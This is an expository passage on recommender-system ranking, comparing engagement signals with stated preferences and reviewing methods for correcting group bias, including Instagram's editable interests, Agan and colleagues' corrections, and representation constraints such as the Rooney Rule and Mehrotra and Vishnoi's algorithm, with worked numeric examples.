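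Accounts that had used "Not Interested" probably saw fewer videos on the topic, and an account can return to a topic only if the feed still shows it. Their lower relapse rate therefore does not prove that tapping the button affects TikTok's recommendations for longer than skipping a video does.

Automated accounts have no opinions, so the study measured control over topics, not satisfaction. Real users also like videos, follow people and have several interests at once, and few would reject a topic as persistently as these accounts did. Many users may never find the button, because it appears only in the share menu or after a long press on the video.

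#### Editable interests on Instagram

Explicit requests have a more lasting effect in Instagram's "Your Algorithm". *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind it. A language model uses the user's recent activity to list their interests in plain words, and the user can add or remove entries. A removal stays in effect until the user reverses it, whatever the system later infers from their behaviour.

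The list also provides direct evidence of how often the system infers the wrong interests from behaviour. When 393 users checked 7,261 listed interests, they rated about 88.5% accurate. Of the interests that users rejected, 41% came from content they had viewed without personal interest, and another 29% were interests they no longer had.

Removing an interest from the list does not always keep it out of the feed. In a randomised experiment, a stronger filter that also demoted similar content reduced same-day reappearances of rejected interests by 11.8% compared with the existing filter.

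Requests to see more of something had a larger effect. On average, users saw a matching video the same day for 79.6% of the interests they added. In a separate experiment, removing everything Instagram does to serve these requests lowered a similar measure by 33.5 percentage points. Many users would therefore have seen a matching video without those efforts.

Users liked 11.55% of the matching videos, compared with 9.90% of the other recommendations they saw, but they skipped the matching videos slightly more often and spent 10% less time on them. A ranker trained on likes would promote these videos, while one trained on watch time would demote them. The comparison did not include satisfaction ratings, which could have shown whether likes or watch time better reflected satisfaction. It was also not randomised, so the two sets of videos may have differed in other ways, such as length.

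### Correcting for biased behaviour

The methods from Meta and Kuaishou aim to improve recommendations in general. Agan and colleagues propose two corrections for the kind of own-group advantage they found in Facebook's News Feed. They present both as illustrations and do not test them.

#### Predicting where behaviour is wrong

The first correction needs a small sample of posts for which the platform knows both u, how much the user wants to see the post, and c, whether the user engaged with it. The platform trains a model to predict u − c from the post's and the user's features, x. Agan and colleagues call the result bias(x). The platform then adds it to the predicted engagement of every post:

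corrected score = predicted engagement + bias(x)

Here is how this would work for three invented posts, with u measured as the share of users who say they want to see such a post.

| | Photo from an own-group friend | Photo from an out-group friend | Angry political post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who wanted such posts (survey sample) | 28% | 30% | 18% |
| Users who engaged with such posts (survey sample) | 28% | 22% | 33% |
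| Bias(x), in percentage points | 0 | +8 | −15 |
| Predicted engagement with this post | 30% | 24% | 35% |
| **Corrected score** | **30** | **32** | **20** |

The political post would have ranked first and the out-group friend's photo last. After the correction, the order is reversed.

If every prediction were perfect, adding u − c to c would give u, so the platform could have predicted stated preferences directly. The correction is useful if errors in behaviour follow simpler patterns than preferences do, because simpler patterns take fewer answers to learn. For example, people's tastes in photos may vary in thousands of ways, while their tendency to pass over out-group friends may be much the same for all photos.

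The platform can make this correction without recording anyone's race or religion. Agan and colleagues reason that a ranker can disadvantage a group only if its features partly reveal who belongs to that group, and the correction can use the same features. But the correction may remove only part of the gap, because a ranker that learns from billions of actions can detect faint signs of group membership, while a correction that learns from a few thousand answers may detect only the obvious ones.

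The method also assumes that the answers are free of the bias it is meant to remove. If users overstate their interest in out-group posts by eight points out of politeness, the whole correction for the second photo is a mistake. Finally, u and c must be on the same scale. A platform that collects ratings from 1 to 7 has to decide which ratings count as wanting to see a post, and a different cut-off may change the corrections.

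#### Extrapolating from quick to careful actions

The second correction compares an action that people take quickly with one that they think about more, and it does not need a survey of preferences. Many platforms record both kinds of action. When Agan and colleagues surveyed 576 adults about social media, streaming and shopping sites, respondents reported considering some actions much more carefully than others.

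Suppose bias lowers the rate of a quick action by b₁ for out-group posts and the rate of a careful action by a smaller amount, b₂. Suppose also that the two rates would both equal u without any bias. Then

quick rate = u − b₁

careful rate = u − b₂

and therefore

u = careful rate + (careful rate − quick rate) × b₂ / (b₁ − b₂)

If the quick rate for the out-group friend's photo is 18% and the careful rate is 26%, we know only that b₁ is eight points larger than b₂. The trend suggests that u, the rate after full reflection, would be higher than 26%, but the two rates don't determine it. If careful actions are unbiased, u is 26%, but it is 30% if b₂ is four points and 34% if b₂ is eight points.

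To narrow this down, Agan and colleagues suggest asking people how automatic each action is. The platform would still have to assume how bias depends on automaticity, and a modest difference in people's ratings can change the correction considerably. If bias is proportional to automaticity and people rate the quick action as three times as automatic as the careful one, b₂ is four points and u is 30%. If they rate it as only twice as automatic, u is 34%.

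The two actions must also express the same preference. On X, replies were almost unrelated to users' values, although writing a reply probably takes more thought than tapping a like. A platform that treated replies as a more careful version of likes would wrongly count arguments as signs of interest.

Agan and colleagues point out that the first correction is a special case of the second, in which the careful action is a survey answer and its bias is zero. A platform with even a few trustworthy answers can therefore avoid guessing b₂.

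### Do average gains close group gaps?

Neither Meta's announcement nor the EASQ paper reports results for separate groups of users or creators, so it is unknown whether either system narrowed any gap between groups. Kuaishou's two scenarios are different parts of its service, not different groups of people. Meta lists related problems as future work, including bias in its survey sample and recommendations for "diverse user cohorts".

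Average satisfaction can rise while the gap between groups of users widens. Suppose a new ranker raises satisfaction from 60% to 64% among 80% of users but lowers it from 50% to 49% among the other 20%. Average satisfaction rises from 58% to 61%, but the gap between the two groups grows from 10 to 15 percentage points. Google's experiment with weighted survey answers had a mild version of this problem, because the people who answered surveys most often fared slightly worse.

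A survey-based model can also carry over a bias against some creators. Suppose users want to see two photos equally, but the main model predicts 30% engagement for the own-group friend's photo and 24% for the out-group friend's. If a small layer receives only these predictions, it will estimate that users want the second photo less, because lower engagement usually goes with lower satisfaction. To treat the photos equally, the layer needs other inputs that distinguish them and enough survey answers about each kind of photo. Meta's layer has additional inputs, but Meta does not report whether they correct the bias.

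The same behaviour can indicate different levels of satisfaction in different groups of users. On the invented music service B, younger listeners were satisfied with 80% of the songs they finished and older listeners with 60%. If younger listeners give 80% of the survey answers, a model that pools all the answers will estimate 76% for both groups, which is 16 points too high for older listeners.

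This error does no harm if it is the same for all of an older listener's songs, because a listener's songs are ranked only against each other. It changes the ranking if, for example, older listeners switch off loud songs they dislike but let slow ones run on. The model would then overrate slow songs. It could correct this by learning a separate pattern for older listeners, provided that enough of them answer.

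A score that predicts satisfaction equally well for every group of creators may still leave one group with few places at the top of the rankings. A platform that wants to avoid this needs rules on the mix of items as well as better scores.

To learn whether a correction narrows a gap, a platform has to compare the groups' satisfaction under both the old and new rankers. Detecting a change in the gap takes about four times as many answers as detecting a gap of that size, because the platform has to estimate the gap under each ranker and both estimates are uncertain. If about 70% of users are satisfied, detecting a five-point change takes roughly 10,800 answers. Meta collects thousands of answers a day, so it could probably run such a test within a few weeks.

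## Correcting selections with representation rules

A platform can also keep its relevance scores and change how it selects items. A representation constraint sets a minimum or maximum number of selected items from each group. People usually defend such constraints as fair to the items' creators, but if one group's scores are too low, a constraint can also raise the total latent utility, or true value, of what users see.

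### A choice of two videos

Suppose a platform has room for two of six videos, and scores group B's videos at 40% of their true value.

| Video | True value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B1 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| B2 | 0.7 | 0.28 |
| B3 | 0.2 | 0.08 |

The platform picks A1 and A2 by score, and together they are worth 1.5. A rule requiring one video from each group selects A1 and B1 instead, which are worth 1.7, the most of any pair. Applying the rule doesn't require knowing that the platform scores B at 40%, because B1 still has the highest score in its group.

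Now suppose B's low scores are accurate and B1 is worth 0.32. The rule selects the same two videos, but they are worth only 1.22 in total, compared with 1.5 for the videos selected without the rule.

The scores are identical in both cases, so only outside evidence, such as satisfaction ratings, can show which case is real. The scores can't be used to judge the rule either, because measured by them the rule always appears to lower value by 0.28, even when it raises true value by 0.2. *Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints* (2025), a study of hiring algorithms, therefore measures the effect of its parity rule twice, once by the biased signals and once by true values.

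### When a reserved place raises value

*Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) introduced the standard model of this problem. It studies the Rooney Rule, which the National Football League adopted in 2002 to require teams to interview at least one minority candidate for head coach. In the model, the true values of two groups of candidates come from the same distribution. A committee divides one group's values by a bias factor and picks the candidates with the highest resulting values. The value of a selection is the sum of its members' true values.

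The rule changes the selection only if the committee would otherwise have picked nobody from the under-scored group. In that case, it replaces the committee's last choice with the member of that group who has the highest score.

In the extreme case, a committee fills two places and ranks everyone in one group below everyone in the other. The rule then replaces the favoured group's second-best candidate with the under-scored group's best. Suppose that value follows a power law in which doubling the value threshold leaves a quarter as many people above it. On average, the favoured group's second-best candidate is then worth half as much as its best, and so is the best candidate in a group a quarter of the size. The rule therefore helps if the under-scored group is more than a quarter as large as the other.

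If the committee is less biased, it passes over fewer strong candidates, so the rule needs a larger group to pay off. These thresholds come from the paper's formula, with the same power law, two places and many candidates:

| Size of under-scored group relative to the other | The rule raises expected value if the group's scores are below |
|---|---|
| Equal | 54% of true value |
| Half | 35% of true value |
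| 30% | 11% of true value |
| 20% | Never |

When one group is scored at 40% of its true value, the rule would therefore help on average if the two groups were the same size, but not if the under-scored group were half the size of the other.

The effect of reserving places also depends on how value is distributed. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that reserving one of two places raises expected value under almost any bias if value has a ceiling, the groups are equally large and there are enough candidates. The gain may be small, because both groups then have candidates close to the ceiling.

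The model can also estimate bias from past decisions. With equal groups and the same power law, if 20% of past hires came from the under-scored group, the best estimate is that the committee halved that group's values. But this estimate depends on the assumption that both groups have the same distribution of true value. If one group's values were really lower, an unbiased committee could have produced the same 20%. Kleinberg and Raghavan defend the assumption by arguing that real differences often seem small compared with the effects of bias, and that equal groups are the first case to understand, but neither reason shows that the assumption holds on a particular platform.

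### Proportional rules for ranked lists

*Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2020) extends the model to rankings, where items near the top count for more. Its rules set a minimum number of items from each group in the top one, the top two and so on. The paper proves that some set of minimums always recovers the best possible ranking, however strong the bias. But setting those minimums exactly requires knowing the true values.

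If both groups' values come from the same distribution, a much simpler rule comes close. A group that makes up 30% of all items gets at least 30% of the places at every depth of the list. The argument has three steps:

1. If group has nothing to do with value, the best ranking mixes the groups like a shuffled deck, so each group's share of the top places is close to its share of all items.
2. The bias shrinks all of a group's scores by the same factor, so the order within the group is still correct.
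3. The rule therefore takes about the right number of items from each group, and the scores pick the right ones.

The platform again does not need to know the size of the bias. Celis and colleagues prove the result for values spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Suppose a platform chooses 100 of 1,000 such items, 500 from each group. The best 100 have true values above 0.9 and average 0.95. If the platform scores group A accurately but group B at less than 80% of true value, the top 100 items in A outscore everything in B. Group B then gets no items on the list and loses its whole audience. The list's average value falls only to 0.90, so users lose about 5% of the value. Users lose more if the accurately scored group is small. With 200 items in A and 800 in B, scoring B at less than half of true value lowers the average to 0.75.

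#### A test on exam scores

Celis and colleagues tested the rule on the 2009 entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology, which about 385,000 people took, a quarter of them women. They first treated the exam scores as true values and simulated an employer who marked women down. Requiring a minimum share of women, up to the proportional level, raised the true value of the ranking, even though men's and women's scores were distributed somewhat differently.

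They then assumed that the exam understated women's ability, and raised women's scores until the averages matched. With 10,000 places, a minimum share for women raised the average value of those admitted only if it was between 11% and 19.4%. The best share was 15%, and the proportional share of about 25% lowered the average. The likely reason is that women's scores were less spread out (a standard deviation of 39 points, compared with 52 for men), so fewer women were among the top few per cent even after the adjustment. A proportional rule works only if the groups' scores are similar at the top, where the selection takes place, as well as on average.

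#### Rescaling scores instead

If a platform knew the factor by which bias lowers a group's scores, it could divide the scores by that factor and would not need a quota. Vardasbi, de Rijke and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Group Membership Bias on the Quality and Fairness*, estimate the factor by trying many values and keeping the one that makes the two groups' scores most alike. They tested this by adding a known bias to real data. For films grouped by country of origin, they multiplied one group's scores by about 0.80, and the method estimated 0.82.

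For the Indian exam, the estimate was 0.73 instead of 0.80. If the simulated bias was against women, the method may have counted the existing difference in scores as part of the bias. Measured from the lowest score in the data, women's average was already 92% of men's, and 92% of 0.80 is about 0.73.

A representation constraint relies on a similar assumption about equal groups, but unlike rescaling, it still works if a prejudiced evaluator gives one group arbitrarily low scores, as Celis and colleagues point out.

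Vardasbi and colleagues also argue that group bias is a meaningful concept only where relevance is the same for everyone, as in university admissions. The concept does not apply to a search for a roommate, where relevance depends on who is searching. Most recommenders predict personal taste, so a group's low scores for one user may reflect that user's preferences rather than bias.

### When similar items add less and less

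So far, the value of a list has been the sum of its items' values. But a fifth western usually adds less to an evening's choices than the first. Mehrotra and Vishnoi study lists whose value has this form:

F(S) = Σⱼ gⱼ( Σᵢ Wᵢⱼ )

Here S is the set of selected items, Wᵢⱼ is the value of item i in category j, and gⱼ is a function that rises more and more slowly. If g is a square root and each western is worth 1, the first adds 1, the second 0.41 and the third 0.32. Researchers have used such formulas for recommendations on Amazon Music and playlists on Spotify.

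#### Why a fixed rule can fail

In a hypothetical example, a platform lists 100 films from a large catalogue of action films and westerns, each worth 1 in its category. Each action film adds 1 to the list's value. Each of the first 55 westerns adds 2, and further westerns add nothing because the user wants only 55. Group A made 40% of the films in each category, and the platform scores these films accurately. Group B made the other 60%, which the platform scores at 20% of their true value.

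| List | Westerns | Action films | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 55 | 45 | 155 |
| Highest-scoring under a proportional rule | 100 | 0 | 110 |

The second list follows the rule exactly, with 40 films from A and 60 from B. But the 60 westerns from B appear to be worth only 12, so the platform calculates a total of 52 for westerns and keeps adding more of them. The bias has upset the balance between categories, which a rule about the balance between groups does not correct.

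The loss can be much larger. If A made only 1% of the films, the platform scored B at 4%, and the user wanted just five westerns, the same rule would produce a list worth 10 when 105 was possible.

Mehrotra and Vishnoi prove a general version of this result. They consider rules that cap each group at a fixed share of the list, a multiple of its share of all items, or a combination of the two. Equal and proportional representation are examples. For any such rule and any percentage, however small, there is a case in which the selected list almost certainly achieves no more than that percentage of the best possible value.

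This result covers the worst case, and fixed rules can work under other assumptions. *Subset Selection Based On Multiple Rankings in the Presence of Bias* (Boehmer, Celis and colleagues, 2023) studies lists chosen from many users' rankings, all drawn independently from the same distribution. A fixed rule can then come close to the best list if there are enough rankings. The number needed can grow exponentially with the number of items if only each user's first choice counts, but it grows much more slowly if every position earns points.

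### The 2023 algorithm

Mehrotra and Vishnoi's solution is to work out the number of items per category from a group whose scores are accurate. In the film example, it works as follows:

1. Take group A as the reference group. It made 40% of the films, so each of its films stands for 2.5 films in the catalogue.
2. Start with A's ten highest-scored films in each category. Ten is the square root of the list's length, and this step makes sure that no category starts with too few.
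3. Keep adding whichever of A's films raises the value most, until there are 40. This gives 22 westerns, which stand for the 55 that the user wants, and 18 action films.
4. Multiply by 2.5 to get the numbers for the whole list, 55 westerns and 45 action films.
5. Fill each category in proportion, taking the highest-scored films in each group. The list gets 22 westerns from A and 33 from B, then 18 action films from A and 27 from B.

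The result has a value of 155, the best possible. Group B's scores determine which of its films appear but don't affect the number of westerns. The paper's pseudocode leaves out the multiplication in step 4, although the text requires the category totals to add up to the length of the list.

Mehrotra and Vishnoi prove that the algorithm comes arbitrarily close to the best value if the list is long enough and four premises hold. The required length grows with the eighth power of the number of categories and the tenth power of one over the smallest group's share. For two categories, two equal groups, items of nearly equal value and a 10% margin, the formula gives about 2.6 billion items before constants and logarithms. Mehrotra and Vishnoi did not try to make this number small, but the proof gives little information about how the algorithm performs on a list of 100.

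### Do the premises hold?

The algorithm needs a reference group with accurate scores. If the platform in the film example scored A's westerns at double their true value, 11 of them would seem to meet the demand for 55, and the final list would contain only about 28 westerns. If the value of westerns rose with a square root instead of stopping at a fixed number, the same error would put too many westerns on the list. Stereotypes could cause this kind of error, for example by raising the scores of westerns led by men and lowering those of romances led by men. The paper allows the bias against other groups to vary by category, but the reference group's scores must be free of bias.

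Group membership must also be unrelated to true value, as it is in the model, which assigns items to groups at random. Casting is not random. If men lead most of the strongest westerns, reserving a proportional share for other leads will replace some good westerns with weaker ones. Mehrotra and Vishnoi show a general form of the problem with the six videos: if both the true values and the groups can be arbitrary, no algorithm can guarantee any share of the best value.

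Categories must not overlap, or the algorithm cannot fill them separately. *Grumpier Old Men* is both a comedy and a romance, so choosing it as a comedy changes how many more romances the user wants.

Finally, the bias must preserve the order within each group. If the scores in the six-video example put B's three videos in random order, the reserved place would go to a video worth 0.57 on average. The pair would be worth 1.47, slightly less than the 1.5 without the rule. A campaign against a single film, such as the one against the 2016 *Ghostbusters*, also violates this condition because it lowers that film's rating but not those of other films led by women. A proportional rule may therefore pass over *Ghostbusters* and promote a worse film from the same group.

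A proportional rule can still help when scores are noisy. Mehrotra and Vishnoi cite earlier work in which such rules raised true value when one group's scores were merely noisier. Noise can be more damaging to other fairness rules. *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) examines equalised odds, which requires that decisions not depend on group among cases with the same true label. In its example, when all the noise was in one group, the only decisions that satisfied the rule ignored the data. A representation constraint is less restrictive, since the platform can still use accurate scores to choose within the group without noise.

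### What the simulations found

Mehrotra and Vishnoi first tested the algorithm on simulated data, choosing 50 of 250 songs. It achieved more than 95% of the best possible value even when one group's scores were less than 1% of their true value. A method that ignored the groups lost up to 25%. But the simulations assigned songs to groups at random, left one group's scores accurate and preserved the order within groups, so three of the four premises held by design. The reported comparison also left out the simple proportional rule, so it does not show whether the extra steps were necessary.

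One of the two invented datasets had overlapping categories, but it barely tested the effect of overlap. The list's value was almost a plain sum of the songs' popularity, because each song's popularity added about 1,000 or more, while the two terms with diminishing returns could add at most 0.71 combined.

#### The MovieLens simulation

The test on real data used MovieLens 20M and the five genres in which films led by men had at least twice the average relevance score of other films: action, adventure, crime, war and western. For each of the 31 combinations of one or more of these genres, the researchers repeatedly drew a random user who had rated at least 200 films and selected 50 to 200 of those films. The methods used only the relevance scores, and the researchers judged each list by its films' average star rating.

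| Result for the algorithm | Sets of genres |
|---|---|
| At least 3% better than both a proportional rule and no rule | 14 |
| Similar, within 1% | 13 |
| Up to 2% worse than no rule | 4 |

On a rating of around 3.5 stars, a 3% gain is about a tenth of a star. The algorithm did best on 14 of the 31 sets even though the genres overlap, which is some evidence that it can work when its assumptions don't hold.

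This result is weaker evidence that the algorithm corrected a bias. The methods aimed for a mix of genres, with diminishing returns for each additional film in a genre, but the lists were judged by their average rating, which ignores the mix. Each film's rating was also an average over all users. The researchers had the ratings of the user whose films they were choosing from, but did not use them to judge the list.

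The ratings may also have risen because reserving places for films not led by men brought in more dramas and fewer action films. Dramas average about 3.4 stars on MovieLens and action films about 3.1, so this change could raise the average rating even if every relevance score was correct. This matters because it is uncertain whether those scores are biased at all. A useful control would lower the films' average relevance by the same amount without considering who led them. If ratings rose just as much, the gain would not be due to correcting a bias.

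### Several lists and repeated choices

A recommender often fills several rows or pages at once, and some are better places to appear than others. *Centralized Selection with Preferences in the Presence of Biases* (Celis, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) studies a similar problem, in which candidates compete for places at several institutions and prefer some to others. An overall quota can admit enough candidates from a group whose scores are too low but send most of them to institutions they did not want.

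In a simulation with the Indian exam scores, members of the under-scored group were at most half as likely as the other group to get their first choice under an overall quota, but at least 90% as likely under a proportional quota at each institution. The paper also proves that separate quotas achieve nearly the best total value, assuming as before that true values in both groups come from the same distribution. For a streaming service, this suggests setting a rule for each row of the homepage, because a rule for the whole page could be met by putting the under-scored titles in the bottom row.

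People may also change their behaviour in response to the selection. *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection* (2025) models candidates who react to the bias they expect. With two equal groups, moderate bias and a tenth of candidates selected, the disadvantaged group's selection rate was at most a fifth of the other group's. If creators likewise put less work into videos they expect a platform to rank low, the true value of those videos will fall. The low scores will then be more accurate, and a proportional rule will do less good.

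A rule could also reduce the bias behind the scores. *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias* (2020) considers a panel that learns the true value of the people it selects, and may therefore become less biased as it selects more people from the under-scored group. A recommender could learn similarly, but only if it records what users thought of the items the rule adds. If it records only clicks, and users click on one group's items less than their opinions of those items would justify, more exposure will produce more data with the same bias.

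To check whether a rule helps, a platform can show some users the list with the rule and others the list without it, then compare ratings of the items the rule added with ratings of those it removed. Comparing the average ratings of the item groups would not show whether the rule helps. In the six-video example, group A's videos are worth 0.60 on average and group B's 0.57, yet replacing A2 with B1 raises the total. If each additional similar item adds less value, ratings of the swapped items are not enough either, and the platform has to ask users about the whole list.
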